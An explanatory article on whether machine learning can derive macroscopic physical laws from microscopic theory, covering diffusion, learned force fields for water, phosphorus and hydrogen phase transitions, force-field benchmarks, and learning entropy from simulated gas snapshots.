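# Can machine learning discover emergent macroscopic laws from microscopic theory?

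## Microscopic theories, macroscopic laws and what counts as discovering one

A microscopic theory, such as quantum mechanics for electrons or Newton's laws for colliding spheres, gives the rules that govern the parts of a system. A macroscopic law relates a few large-scale quantities of the same system and can be used without tracking the parts. Examples include Fourier's law, by which heat flows from hot to cold in proportion to the temperature gradient, and the Navier–Stokes equations for viscous fluids.

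Deriving a macroscopic law from the rules for the microscopic parts is often hard, even when those rules are not in doubt. This was the theme of the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More is Different". Quantum mechanics governs the atoms in a solid, for example, yet E, Han and Zhang (2021) report in *Machine-learning-assisted modeling* that researchers agree little on large-scale equations for solids beyond the simplest elastic ones. Machine learning, in which a program adjusts its own parameters to fit data, might help close such gaps. Judging whether it does requires some ideas from statistical physics.

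### From atoms to averages

The full microscopic state of a box of argon gas consists of the position and velocity of every atom, which is six numbers each for perhaps 10²⁰ atoms. Lebowitz (2014), in *Microscopic Origin of Emergent Collective Behavior of Macroscopic Systems*, describes a much cruder alternative, which divides the box into many cells, though far fewer than there are atoms, and records only the number of particles, the total momentum and the energy in each. With a million cells, five million numbers replace 6×10²⁰. This replacement of many microscopic quantities by fewer averaged or grouped ones is called coarse-graining.

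The averages often obey laws of their own because of scale separation, meaning that the atoms move much faster, and over much shorter distances, than the macroscopic quantities change. Each cell reaches local equilibrium long before its contents change noticeably, and it holds so many atoms that random fluctuations mostly average out. In a cell of 10¹⁴ gas atoms, the number of atoms fluctuates by about one part in ten million. Lebowitz compares this to the law of large numbers and says the disparity of scales makes statistical predictions precise enough to be called laws.

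The laws fail where the disparity is missing. Euler's equations describe the flow of a dense gas well, but they break down in a thin gas, where a molecule typically travels farther between collisions than the distances of interest. E and colleagues write that, as of 2021, no replacement of the same kind had won wide acceptance. Euler's equations are therefore an effective theory, which means they are accurate within a stated range of conditions and do not describe the microscopic details underneath.

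Many theories treated as microscopic are also effective theories. Molecular dynamics, the standard way to simulate matter from its parts, moves particles step by step under the forces between them. For real materials, the particles are usually atomic nuclei that obey Newton's laws, and the electrons appear only through the forces. *Deep learning of thermodynamic laws from microscopic dynamics* (Kuroyanagi and Yuge, 2025) simulates a simpler system of up to 2,000 soft discs in an insulated box with a movable piston. Each time step is about a thousandth of the time a typical disc takes to travel its own radius. The rules of motion do not refer to entropy or pressure.

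The remaining difficulty is closure. Averaging an equation rarely gives an equation for the averages alone, because the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages. In a turbulent flow, each velocity component can be written as a mean plus a fluctuation, u = U + u′ and v = V + v′. The average of uv is then UV plus the average of u′v′, and the mean flow does not determine this second term, which is part of the Reynolds stress. *Data-driven discovery of governing differential equations across physical systems* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the central closure problem of fluid dynamics. A closure is a rule that expresses such unresolved effects in terms of the macroscopic variables, so that their equations can be solved. A similar problem arises in gases, where the equation for the density contains the momentum, the equation for the momentum contains the stress,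 and the sequence continues indefinitely unless a closure ends it.

### The diffusion equation from random steps

Diffusion, the spreading of ink in still water, is simple enough to derive in full. Picture particles on a line, called walkers. Every τ seconds each walker steps a distance a to the left or to the right with equal odds, independently of the other walkers and of its own past. Let p(x,t) be the probability of finding a walker at position x at time t. A walker that is at x after the next step must have come from x−a or x+a, and half of the walkers at each of those places step the right way. So

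p(x, t+τ) = ½[p(x−a, t) + p(x+a, t)].

Nothing is approximate yet. Now suppose that p changes little over one step, and expand each side in a Taylor series:

p(x, t+τ) = p + τ ∂p/∂t + ½τ² ∂²p/∂t² + …

p(x±a, t) = p ± a ∂p/∂x + ½a² ∂²p/∂x² ± …

In the average of p(x−a, t) and p(x+a, t) the terms with odd powers of a cancel, because left and right are equally likely. The bare p cancels between the two sides of the equation. Keeping the lowest surviving term on each side leaves τ ∂p/∂t = ½a² ∂²p/∂x², or

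∂p/∂t = D ∂²p/∂x², with D = a²/2τ.

*Computational Physics* (2015) reaches the same equation by letting a and τ shrink to zero while D = a²/2τ stays fixed. If a is 1 micrometre and τ is 1 millisecond, D is 5×10⁻¹⁰ m²/s. The walker's typical distance from its starting point grows as √(2Dt), reaching about 32 micrometres after a second and 1.9 millimetres after an hour. A walker that never turned back would cover 3.6 metres in that hour.

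The steps don't need a fixed length. Einstein (1905), in *On the Motion of Small Particles Suspended in Liquids at Rest*, allowed any distribution of small displacements that was symmetric between left and right, and found that only the mean square displacement enters D. Very different distributions therefore lead to the same diffusion law, unless very long jumps are common enough to make the mean square infinite, in which case the walkers spread faster than √t. Physicists use the term universality when systems with different parts obey the same macroscopic law. They explain many cases with renormalization, which repeatedly averages over short distances, but other cases come as a surprise. For example, Lebowitz and colleagues derived an equation for the boundary between two phases in a noisy lattice of spins, and Lebowitz reports that the same equation turned up in thin liquid films and in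 quantum transport.

Three choices went into the derivation without much notice: a variable, a closure and a limit.

The density p was a sufficient variable only because a walker's next step did not depend on its last. If walkers tended to keep their direction, two crowds with identical densities could have different futures, because one could be heading left and the other right. Predicting the density would then require the current as well. Plank, Simpson and Baker (2025), in *Random walk models in the life sciences*, note that walkers that move at constant speed and reverse at random obey the telegraph equation, which has a second time derivative and reduces to diffusion only at long times. In the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, by contrast, every spin interacts with the average of all the others, and the magnetization alone fully describes the dynamics (*Scalable learning of macroscopic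 stochastic dynamics*, 2025). For something like a bacterium, Lebowitz considered the choice of macroscopic variables an unsolved problem.

The equation was closed because the walkers were assumed to ignore one another. If each site can hold at most one walker, and any attempted step onto an occupied site is aborted, the equation for the average occupancy u of a site contains the probability that two neighbouring sites are both occupied. An equation for that pair probability would in turn contain probabilities for triples. Plank and colleagues close the equation for u with the mean-field assumption that neighbouring sites are independent, which lets them replace the pair probability with the product of the two sites' occupancy probabilities.

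When walkers are equally likely to step left or right, the pair terms cancel and plain diffusion returns with the same D, so you can't tell from the density whether the walkers were crowding each other. When they prefer one direction, crowding does affect the density, because it changes the flow due to drift from vu to vu(1−u), where v is the drift speed of a lone walker. The mean-field assumption fails if walkers multiply quickly, because offspring cluster around their parents and neighbouring sites are no longer independent.

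In the limit, a and τ went to zero with a²/τ fixed. If a/τ had stayed fixed instead, D would have gone to zero and nothing would have spread. Lebowitz makes the same point with crowded walkers. On a line of 1,000 sites, walkers without a preferred direction produce almost no large-scale change in about 1,000 steps, and diffusion appears only after around a million. If the walkers have a fixed preference for one side, 1,000 steps are enough for large-scale change, but the density then follows Burgers' equation, in which it travels as a wave and can pile up into a sharp front.

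In the diffusive limit the walkers' speed a/τ goes to infinity, so the diffusion equation immediately assigns some probability to every distance. In the numerical example, no walker can be more than a millimetre away after one second, but the equation gives a density there of about 10⁻²¹⁷ times the central one, an error too small to matter. For a density that varies over a millimetre, each of the first terms dropped from the Taylor series is less than a millionth of the terms kept. Over a few micrometres, or a few steps, the equation is not a good description. Einstein included this condition in his definition of τ, which had to be very short compared with any observation but long enough for successive displacements to be independent.

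### Five achievements under one name

"Discovering a macroscopic law" can refer to at least five things, and a method may manage one of them without the others.

1. Reproducing collective behaviour by simulation. Plank and colleagues started 1,071 walkers in a strip across the middle of a grid and ran 200 time steps. The averaged density came out close to the solution of the diffusion equation. The run produced the spreading without producing the equation, and a different starting arrangement would need another run.

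2. Finding the right variables. In the crowded version of that simulation a marked walker at the centre hardly moved, while the density of the whole spread just as it had without crowding. Somebody had to see that the density was the thing to follow.

3. Finding a closed law for those variables. Adolf Fick wrote down the diffusion equation in 1855 by analogy with the flow of heat, and needed no theory of molecules. A closed law need not even be a formula. A trained network that takes the density now and returns the density a minute later would qualify, if it worked for starting conditions it had not met.

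4. Deriving the law from the microscopic theory. Einstein did this half a century after Fick, and the derivation gave more than the equation. It tied D to the temperature, the viscosity of the liquid, the size of the particle and the number of molecules in a mole, so that anyone who measured the spreading could count molecules. Derivations also differ in how much they assume. The walkers step at random because the rule says so, whereas molecules under Newton's laws do not toss coins. Lebowitz wrote in 2014 that, with few exceptions, mathematicians could derive such equations rigorously only from rules that already contained chance.

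5. Doing any of these where people had not. To recover a law is to find one that people already knew. To invent one is to find a law that nobody had, and that later tests support.

Einstein's paper contains both recovery and invention. It recovers the diffusion equation, which Einstein called well known. The new part was a prediction of how far single particles wander, about 0.8 micrometres in a second and 6 in a minute for a sphere one micrometre across in water at 17 °C. Existing data on suspended grains were too imprecise for Einstein to judge whether their jittering was the motion he had predicted. Jean Perrin's measurements confirmed the prediction within a few years.

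Recovering known laws is a sensible way to test a method, because its result can be compared with the known answer, but the test can easily become too lenient. A researcher who knows the answer may be guided by it when choosing the variables, the amount of smoothing and the list of candidate terms, and the equation may have been in a language model's training data. Lou and colleagues observe that the usual benchmarks generate data from known equations and mainly check whether a method can recover them under idealized conditions. They recommend test sets that are not public. When a method proposes a new law, there is no known answer to compare it with. Different equations can fit the same short, noisy record equally well, and only predictions outside that record can distinguish them.

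Most work on equation discovery, the search for a short formula or differential equation that fits data, addresses a narrower task than getting from a microscopic theory to a macroscopic law. Lou and colleagues describe a common version in which the researcher supplies measurements of a quantity over space and time and a library of candidate terms, and the program looks for the few terms whose weighted sum gives the quantity's rate of change. For the walkers, the input would be the density p at many places and times, and the library might hold p, p², ∂p/∂x and ∂²p/∂x². A successful search would give ∂²p/∂x² a weight of 5×10⁻¹⁰ m²/s and every other term a weight of zero.

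That would be a closed law found from data. But the program was given the density, already averaged over a suitable distance, and did not use the rule for a single step. Kuroyanagi and Yuge make the general point that such methods typically get microscopic laws from microscopic data, or macroscopic laws from macroscopic data. Starting from the walkers' individual tracks is a different problem, because the program or its user must first decide what to average and over what distance.

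## Learned force fields and the collective behaviour they predict

The random walkers were easy to simulate because the rule for a single step was simple. For atoms in a real material, the rule is the force on each nucleus, which depends on the surrounding electrons. Quantum mechanics determines this force, but calculating it takes too long to repeat for the thousands of atoms and millions of time steps that a change of phase can require. Learned force fields approximate the force quickly enough for such simulations, and physicists have used them to predict how water, hydrogen and other substances behave under conditions that are hard to produce in experiments.

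### From electrons to forces

The quantum state of N electrons depends on 3N coordinates at once, which rules out an exact calculation for all but the smallest systems. Density functional theory (DFT) works with the electron density n(r) instead, a function of three coordinates however many electrons there are. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that the density of the lowest-energy state is enough, in principle, to fix the energy. In the usual form,

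E[n] = T_s[n] + ∫ v(r) n(r) dr + E_H[n] + E_xc[n].

T_s is the kinetic energy of imaginary electrons that have the same density but don't interact. The integral is the energy of their attraction to the nuclei, and E_H is the energy of repulsion within the electron cloud, treated as a continuous distribution of charge. Everything else goes into E_xc, the exchange–correlation functional, and nobody knows its exact form. This is another closure problem, because E_xc has to express the unresolved effects through the density alone. Physicists use approximations such as PBE and SCAN, and the choice of approximation affects every result below.

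A learned force field, or machine-learned interatomic potential, imitates the energies and forces from DFT. The researcher first runs DFT on sample arrangements of atoms, often 10,000 or more according to Omranpour, Montero De Hijes and colleagues (2024), in *Perspective*, a review of such models for water. A neural network then learns to map each arrangement to its energy. Most designs follow one that Jörg Behler and Michele Parrinello introduced in 2007, which writes the total energy as a sum over atoms:

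E = E₁ + E₂ + … + E_N.

Each atom's energy term depends only on its neighbours within a cutoff radius, typically 5 to 10 ångströms (Å, a ten-billionth of a metre). In the original design, the network receives quantities built from distances and angles, so rotating or shifting the whole sample doesn't change the predicted energy. Swapping two atoms of the same element doesn't change it either, because all atoms of an element share the same network and the terms can be added in any order. Because the energy is a sum of local terms, a network trained on systems of a hundred atoms can also run on systems of thousands.

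The force on atom i is the negative gradient of the total energy, F_i = −∂E/∂r_i. Training adjusts the network to reduce a weighted sum of its errors in energy, force and often stress, which measures how the energy changes when the simulation box is stretched. Forces provide much more data than energies, because one DFT calculation on 100 atoms gives 300 force components but only one energy. The trained network then replaces DFT at every step of a molecular dynamics simulation.

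Omranpour and colleagues put typical errors at about 1 meV per atom in energy and 100 meV/Å in force. For comparison, the thermal energy kT is about 25 meV at room temperature. The networks are still ten to a hundred times slower than simple empirical force fields, which are hand-chosen formulas with a few fitted parameters. The cutoff also removes long-range electric forces unless the designer adds them separately.

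Networks often do badly on arrangements of atoms unlike those in their training data, and a phase change passes through arrangements that ordinary simulations rarely reach. Yang, Karmakar and Parrinello (2021), in *Liquid-liquid critical point in phosphorus*, dealt with this by training four networks from different random starting points. They used one to run a simulation that deliberately sampled rare states. Wherever the four networks' force predictions conflicted, they ran DFT, added the results to the training data and retrained all four.

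Phosphorus was a good test because experiments had already found an abrupt transition between two of its liquids, an insulating one made of P₄ molecules and a denser, conducting one made of irregular chains. To find such a transition in a simulation, one records how often each density ρ occurs and converts the probability p(ρ) into a free energy,

F(ρ) = −kT ln p(ρ).

Two liquids coexist when F has two equally deep wells. As the temperature rises along the coexistence line, the barrier between the wells shrinks until it vanishes at the critical point, beyond which there is only one liquid. Yang and colleagues recovered the known transition line and placed its critical point near 2,690 K and 0.2 GPa. Experimenters had conjectured a critical point at 2,500 K or above, without firm evidence.

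The researchers, not the network, chose which quantities to follow. Density worked poorly for steering the simulation between the liquids, so they used a peak in the structure factor, which measures regularity in the spacing of atoms. This kind of network also doesn't represent the electrons, so they went back to DFT to see whether selected snapshots conducted electricity.

### The second critical point of water

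Water is densest at 277 K, or 4 °C. When it is cooled below freezing without turning to ice, its compressibility and heat capacity rise steeply, whereas those of most liquids fall. In 1992 Peter Poole, Francesco Sciortino, Ulrich Essmann and Eugene Stanley proposed that deeply supercooled water has two liquid forms, one denser than the other, and that the transition between them ends in a critical point. Fluctuations associated with that point would extend to higher temperatures and explain water's unusual behaviour there. The idea came from simulations with an empirical force field called ST2 and from earlier experiments that found two forms of amorphous ice, in which the molecules have no regular arrangement.

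Other empirical force fields later showed the same transition. But their parameters had been fitted to measurements on water, so they could not show that the transition follows from quantum mechanics. *Liquid-liquid transition in water from first principles* (Gartner, Piaggi and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by using a network trained on DFT calculations with the SCAN functional.

They simulated 192 molecules at 235 K, starting some runs from a dense liquid and others from a light one. At 3,000 bar both kinds of run ended in the light liquid, and at 3,400 bar both ended in the dense one. At 3,200 bar the density stayed near one value for a long time, then jumped to the other and later back. The free-energy barrier between the two liquids was only about 1.5 kT, not much more than the uncertainty. They therefore used a method that samples many temperatures and pressures in one run,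 and found a barrier of about 4 kT at 225 K. The barrier vanished at 242 ± 5 K and 2,950 ± 150 bar, which is their estimate of the critical point.

The training data covered ordinary ices and liquid water over a wide range of conditions, but included no arrangements chosen to represent the transition. Gartner and colleagues infer that the forces in ordinary water and ice contain the information needed to predict it, provided the network reproduces SCAN's energies well enough. One would hope for such a result from a microscopic theory, since nobody had put the collective effect into the fit. The transition's precise location is less certain, because an earlier version of the network, trained on less data, had given 224 K and about 2,690 bar by extrapolation from warmer water, and the later study did not vary the number of molecules.

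In 2025 Sciortino, Francesco Paesani and colleagues published a prediction that the critical point lies at 198 K and 1,250 bar. It came from a network trained on MB-pol, a different description of water based on quantum calculations more accurate than DFT.

Experimental evidence followed in March 2026. Water under these conditions freezes within microseconds, so You, Ladd-Parada and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental evidence of a liquid-liquid critical point in supercooled water*, started with colder amorphous ice and heated it with a five-nanosecond infrared laser pulse. After delays of 12.6 nanoseconds to several microseconds, they took an X-ray scattering pattern with a 50-femtosecond pulse (a femtosecond is a millionth of a nanosecond). The sample heated up at nearly constant volume and then expanded, so its pressure fell during the measurements.

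With dense amorphous ice at low laser energy, the scattering peak for the dense liquid shrank while a separate peak for the light liquid grew, as in an abrupt transition. At 15 J/cm², a single broad peak changed slowly. At 20 J/cm², the peak moved continuously from one position towards the other. A critical point should produce slow, broad fluctuations where an abrupt transition gives way to a smooth one.

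A second line of evidence came from light amorphous ice, whose temperature almost stopped rising as the laser delivered more energy, which meant that its heat capacity had risen. To estimate the critical temperature, You and colleagues fitted this rise with a power law that diverges there, and obtained 210 ± 8 K. They took the exponent, 1.26, from the Ising model, a lattice model of a magnet. By universality, water should have the same critical exponents as this model. Because the fit relied on this prediction, the experiment did not test it.

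The pressure estimate is less direct. The researchers inferred a density of 1.023 g/cm³ from the position of the scattering peak, then converted it to 1,002 ± 151 bar using an extrapolated equation of state, which relates pressure, temperature and density. The equation came from earlier work by Osamu Mishima and T. Sumita, who used it in 2023 to put the critical point at 207 K and 1,050 bar. Because both pressures depend on the same equation, their close match is not an independent check.

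| Estimate | Temperature (K) | Pressure (bar) |
|---|---|---|
| TIP4P/2005, an empirical force field | about 170 | about 1,800 |
| Gartner and colleagues, network trained on SCAN | 242 ± 5 | 2,950 ± 150 |
| Mishima and Sumita, extrapolated measurements | 207 | 1,050 |
| Sciortino, Paesani and colleagues, network trained on MB-pol | 198 | 1,250 |
| You and colleagues, experiment | 210 ± 8 | 1,002 ± 151 |

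The SCAN network put the transition at a temperature about 32 K too high and at nearly three times the inferred pressure. Gartner and colleagues had expected an error in this direction, because SCAN makes the hydrogen bonds between water molecules too strong, which favours the light liquid and moves the transition to higher temperature and pressure. The MB-pol network came much closer, with a temperature 12 K too low and a pressure about 250 bar too high.

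The most serious gap in the experiment is that You and colleagues could not reliably measure the correlation length, the distance over which density fluctuations are linked. This length should grow without limit at a critical point, but scattering from the boundaries between liquid domains swamped the signal. Paesani told Physics Today, in *Experiment closes in on a second critical point of water* (2026), that the work leaves the subject open but shifts the question from whether the point exists to how precisely it can be characterized. Paesani co-wrote the 2025 prediction and so is not a neutral judge, but the remark seems fair.

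People had hypothesised the critical point 30 years before a learned force field first produced it without parameters fitted to measurements. The force fields contributed a derivation by simulation and a numerical prediction published before the experiment, though Mishima and Sumita got at least as close by extrapolating measurements.

### Is the transition in liquid hydrogen sharp or smooth?

Hydrogen at moderate pressure is an insulating fluid of H₂ molecules. Under enough pressure, the molecules break up and the fluid conducts like a metal. Both forms occur inside Jupiter and Saturn. Standard models of these planets assume a sharp boundary between them, with a jump in density, but there is no such boundary if the change is gradual.

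Experiments have not settled whether the change is abrupt or smooth. *Geometry-Based Neural-Network Prediction of Electron Localization Function Topology in Dense Hydrogen*, a 2026 paper on the fluid's electronic structure, reports that some diagnostics show an abrupt change and others a smooth one, at widely different pressures. Early DFT simulations also disagreed, and most later ones found small jumps in density, but they covered only a few hundred atoms for a few picoseconds (ps, a thousandth of a nanosecond).

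Cheng, Mazzola and Ceriotti (2019), in *Evidence for supercritical behavior of high-pressure liquid hydrogen*, trained a network on PBE calculations and ran simulations with it long enough for the results to settle. They estimated that the same work with DFT would have taken several million CPU-years. Density, heat capacity and the molecular fraction all changed smoothly throughout the liquid. When they repeated an earlier group's procedure with a small box, they got a jump in density, but the atoms also nearly stopped diffusing and the molecules lined up in planes. They concluded that the hydrogen in the earlier simulations had partly frozen.

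Cheng and colleagues also fitted a formula to their simulations, and so obtained a macroscopic law as well as a picture. It treats the fluid as a mixture in which a fraction x of the hydrogen is molecular, with a free energy per particle of

g(x) = xΔg + kT[x ln x + (1−x) ln(1−x)] + ωx(1−x).

Here Δg is the free-energy difference between the pure molecular and atomic fluids, the bracket is the entropy of mixing, and ω measures how unfavourable it is to mix the two. The fluid can separate into two phases only if g(x) has two wells, which requires its curvature to be negative somewhere. The curvature, kT/[x(1−x)] − 2ω, is smallest at x = ½, where it equals 4kT − 2ω, so separation is possible only below T = ω/2k. With the fitted values of Δg and ω, the critical point lay near 380 K and 350 GPa, roughly on the melting line, so freezing would hide any transition between liquids. The network supplied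 the numbers for a law whose form, a standard model of mixtures, people had already chosen.

Critics replied that the network missed a transition that was present in DFT itself. Istas, Jensen and colleagues (2024) re-examined the question in *The liquid-liquid phase transition of hydrogen and its critical point*, using a more accurate network, also trained on PBE. They used finite-size scaling, which compares simulation boxes of different sizes, because a sharp change can't be identified from a single box size.

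The reason is that averages in a finite box are always smooth. Suppose there are two phases with volumes per atom that differ by Δv, and let P_t be the pressure at which they are equally stable. At another pressure P, the free energies of the two phases differ by NΔv(P−P_t) for a box of N atoms. The box jumps between the phases, and the ratio of the times it spends in them is the exponential of that difference divided by kT. Averaging the density over both phases gives

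⟨ρ⟩ = ρ_t + D tanh[α(P−P_t)], with α = NΔv/2kT,

where ρ_t is the mean of the two densities and D is half their difference. A larger box gives a steeper curve, with a slope proportional to N, and an infinite box would give a true jump. In a smooth crossover, by contrast, the slope stops depending on N once the box is large compared with the correlation length.

At 1,125 K, Istas and colleagues found densities that differed by only 2–3%. With that difference, the formula gives a change spread over roughly 3 GPa on either side of P_t for 200 atoms, but only 0.3 GPa for 2,048. With 200 atoms, a real transition and a steep crossover therefore look much the same.

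Istas and colleagues fitted a curve of this shape, with an extra term for ordinary compression, to simulations of boxes containing 200 to 2,048 atoms. At 1,125 K the slope grew in proportion to the number of atoms, N. At 1,500 K it did not depend on N, although the curve for any one size looked rather like a transition. Energy fluctuations showed the same pattern. From both analyses, the researchers estimated that the critical point lies at 1,200–1,300 K and 155–160 GPa. Most earlier DFT estimates of the critical temperature were 1,500–2,000 K, and they attribute the difference mainly to those studies not using finite-size scaling.

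Two months later Tenti, Jäckl and colleagues (2025), in *Hydrogen liquid-liquid transition from first principles and machine learning*, reached the opposite conclusion. They too trained a network on PBE, used up to 2,048 atoms and compared box sizes. Their runs lasted up to 600 ps. At 1,100 K and above they found only a smooth crossover. At 950 and 1,000 K, boxes of 128 and 256 atoms showed a sharp transition that disappeared in larger boxes. The small boxes had crystallized, a problem Cheng and colleagues had suspected in earlier work. A sharp transition remained only at 900 K, where the molecular phase was solid. Tenti and colleagues also showed that runs of about 10 ps, typical for DFT, can produce false kinks in the curve of pressure against density.

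One network gives a transition at 1,125 K and the other a crossover at 1,100 K. Box size cannot explain this difference, and the networks themselves are a likelier cause. Istas and colleagues report that their network overestimates pressure by about 4 GPa on the molecular side and somewhat overestimates molecular ordering. The first networks that Tenti and colleagues trained underestimated the energy of one crystal-like arrangement by 6.6 meV per atom, and the arrangement kept appearing at around 1,200 K, where DFT does not produce it. Adding a penalty for energy bias in molecular arrangements fixed this.

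Errors this small matter because the two fluids are so alike. If a network makes one of them too stable by 1 meV per atom, the transition pressure shifts by 1 meV/Δv, where Δv is the difference in volume per atom. For the density difference at 1,125 K, that shift is about 3.5 GPa. Tenti and colleagues' corrected network still makes the atomic liquid too stable by about 0.7 meV per atom on its training data. A constant bias only shifts the transition, but one that varies with the fraction of molecules can create or remove a second minimum in the free energy. Both groups achieved an average error of 2 meV per atom, but this average does not show which kind of bias is present.

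All three groups used PBE and treated the nuclei as classical particles in their main simulations, so their disagreement was strictly about a model of hydrogen. Tenti and colleagues called for revisiting the question with quantum Monte Carlo, which estimates the energy of many interacting electrons by random sampling and is generally more accurate than DFT. In November 2026, *The phase diagram of fluid hydrogen near melting from machine-learned interatomic potentials* reported results from two networks trained on quantum Monte Carlo data. Both predict a sharp transition at 1,800 K and a smooth crossover at 3,000 K. One puts the critical point at 2,100 K and 160 GPa, the other at 2,500 K and 140 GPa.

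This result is the best evidence so far that the transition is real, and it is far from the 380 K and 350 GPa that the first learned force field predicted. The predictions of two networks still differ by 400 K, and experiments have not yet confirmed either one.

### Testing force fields on what they are for

A force field can evidently have a low average error on single arrangements and still predict the wrong collective behaviour. A more demanding test is to have it predict a known macroscopic property.

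In *Benchmarking empirical and machine-learned interatomic potentials using phase diagram predictions for Lead*, Hellyar, Salzbrenner and colleagues (2026) tested how well force fields predict the change in the stacking of lead's atoms under pressure. In experiments, lead switches from a face-centred cubic crystal to a hexagonal close-packed one at 13–14 GPa. The learned force field, trained on cells of only two to six atoms, predicted the change between about 13 and 16 GPa. One empirical force field predicted it at about 58 GPa, and another never produced the hexagonal form in the range studied.

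The researchers used nested sampling, which doesn't require a list of candidate crystals. It starts from random arrangements of atoms and repeatedly replaces the one with the highest enthalpy (energy plus pressure times volume) with a new random one below that limit. The shrinking set of allowed arrangements gives the partition function, the weighted sum over all states from which the thermodynamic properties follow. The researchers still needed known measures of crystal order to identify the phases they found.

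The comparison has weaknesses. The creators of the first empirical force field had reported the transition at 13.3 GPa, and Hellyar and colleagues suspect that the public file they used differs from the original. The learned force field also needed more than 100 times as much computation as the second empirical one, which limited its simulations to 30 atoms. That was enough to show the change of crystal structure but too few to give an accurate melting temperature.

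The force field for lead works for only one element. Developers now also offer general-purpose models, trained on large databases that cover much of the periodic table, which users can apply to a new material without further training. *Dyna-Mat* (Gawkowski, Artrith and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 of these models against 17 molecular dynamics runs made directly with DFT. The materials included pure metals, alloys, perovskites and molecular crystals, at temperatures from 293 to 1,500 K.

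The study sorted the models into four generations by the size and diversity of their training data. The median force error fell from 0.166 eV/Å in the first generation to 0.106, 0.063 and then 0.054 in the next three. Predictions of structure, measured by how often pairs of atoms lie at each distance (the radial distribution function), also improved, but mostly between the first and second generations. Predictions of vibrations improved more slowly, with the median error falling from about 25% to about 17%.

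Pressure did not follow the trend. Its median error was 0.82 GPa in the first generation, 1.04 in the second, 0.82 in the third and 3.40 in the fourth, although one fourth-generation model had the lowest pressure error of all. Gawkowski and colleagues suspect the training data, because the large databases were computed with DFT settings that are precise enough for energies and forces but perhaps not for stresses. This is a serious weakness for anyone mapping a phase diagram, since an error of 0.82 GPa is 8,200 bar, several times the pressure of water's second critical point.

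The worst failure was on Pt₃Co, an alloy of platinum and cobalt. A fourth-generation model called UMA-M-P1 gave a structure error of 21.5%, against 12.2% for the worst first-generation model, and its pressure error was large enough to raise the whole generation's average for alloys to 28 GPa. The DFT run used the crystal's experimental dimensions, which were far from equilibrium for this model. With a smaller model of the same family, letting the crystal relax to its equilibrium size first gave reasonable pressures. A user without a DFT run for comparison might not have noticed the problem.

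Across all the models, lower force errors went with more accurate predictions of structure and vibrations. The benchmark has only one run per material, lasting at most about 20 ps in a box of fixed size, so it does not test whether a model predicts phase transitions correctly.

### Errors inherited from DFT

Even a perfect network would reproduce the errors in its training data. For water, SCAN makes hydrogen bonds too strong, which probably accounts for much of the error in the critical point. For hydrogen, the choice of functional matters even more. Tenti and colleagues cite work in which the transition pressure varied by as much as 200 GPa between functionals, more than the pressure at which Istas and colleagues found their critical point. Estimates of the melting temperature of PBE hydrogen peak between 820 and 1,150 K, whereas a network trained on quantum Monte Carlo data gave more than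 1,700 K.

One remedy is to train the force field on calculations more accurate than DFT, as with MB-pol for water and quantum Monte Carlo for hydrogen. These calculations take much more computing time, and researchers have to repeat them for each new substance.

Another approach is to improve DFT by learning the exchange–correlation functional. Microsoft Research's Skala, released in 2025, replaces the hand-made formula for E_xc with a neural network trained on very accurate molecular energies, computed with methods too slow for routine use. Its typical error is about 1 kcal/mol for the energy needed to pull a small molecule apart into atoms, and it takes about as much computation as ordinary DFT. Such a functional could supply better training data for force fields of many substances at once.

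Chemists call an error of 1 kcal/mol (43 meV per molecule) "chemical accuracy", and it is small enough to predict many reactions. In dense hydrogen, a bias of only 1 meV per atom between the two fluids moves the transition by several gigapascals, so success with small molecules does not show how well a learned functional would do there. That depends largely on whether its errors are the same in both fluids and so cancel.

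## Finding macroscopic variables with neural networks

In the simulations of water, phosphorus and hydrogen, physicists chose in advance to follow quantities such as the density or the fraction of molecules. Writing down or fitting any macroscopic law requires such a choice. For example, Newton's second law depends on mass, which reduces an object's composition to one number. *A Relational Macrostate Theory Guides Artificial Intelligence to Learn Macro* (Zhang and Walker, 2022) points out that physicists had to compare objects to arrive at the concept of mass.

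Once the variables are known, finding their law is ordinary regression, as Nogawa notes in *Dimensional Reduction of Dynamical Systems by Machine Learning* (2022), which looks for the variables and their dynamics together. When the variables are unknown, the search is enormous, because any function of the positions and velocities of all the atoms is a candidate, and almost all of them are useless. A program therefore needs a criterion for a good variable. Researchers have looked for a number that separates earlier states from later ones, a summary of one region that carries information about distant regions, and a feature that two different observations share.

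### Entropy from snapshots of a gas

Entropy makes a good test because it has a precise definition that doesn't involve atoms. *The Physics and Mathematics of the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Lieb and Yngvason, 1999) starts from a relation between equilibrium states called adiabatic accessibility. State Y is accessible from state X, written X ≺ Y, if some process can turn X into Y with no net effect on the surroundings except an exchange of energy with a mechanical source, such as a weight on a pulley. For example, a gas can expand freely into a larger insulated box, but no such process can return it to the smaller box at its old temperature.

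Lieb and Yngvason list six axioms for this relation and add the condition that, of any two states of a system, at least one is accessible from the other. Together, the axioms and this condition are equivalent to the existence of an entropy function S that adds up over subsystems and satisfies S(X) ≤ S(Y) exactly when X ≺ Y.

Kuroyanagi and Yuge tested whether a neural network could learn this ordering from their simulated gas of soft discs. The gas was in a box measuring 300 by 300 disc radii. A piston compressed it to half its volume and let it expand again three times, moving in steps separated by pauses. They simulated 448 such processes, with different numbers of discs, piston speeds and step lengths. Near the end of each pause, they took five images in quick succession, which together formed a "snapshot" of the discs' positions and motion.

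A very slow piston would leave the entropy unchanged. This one moved at roughly a tenth or a half of the discs' typical initial speed, so the entropy crept up over the three cycles. The network received two snapshots from the same process and had to decide which came later. It consisted of twin networks with identical weights, each of which reduced one snapshot to a single number, S̃. The probability that snapshot X₁ came after X₀ was then

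p = 1/(1 + exp[S̃(X₀) − S̃(X₁)]).

After training on 336 processes, with 56 more for validation, the network answered correctly for 95.3% of pairs from the remaining 56. To do this, it needed a combination of energy and volume that tends only to rise. Temperature alone would not have been enough, because compression heats the gas and expansion cools it.

Kuroyanagi and Yuge then checked the learned ordering against each axiom. In the table, R² measures how closely two sets of S̃ values match, and 1 is a perfect match.

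| Axiom | Requirement | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | A state is accessible from itself | Repeat a process from a different microscopic start with the same energy, volume and number of discs | R² = 0.995 |
| Transitivity | If X ≺ Y and Y ≺ Z, then X ≺ Z | None needed | Holds by construction |
| Consistency | If X ≺ Y and X′ ≺ Y′, then X and X′ together ≺ Y and Y′ together | Join two half-boxes into one image | 99.95% agreement |
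| Scaling | If X ≺ Y, the same holds for equal fractions of X and Y | Mask part of each image | 94.2% agreement |
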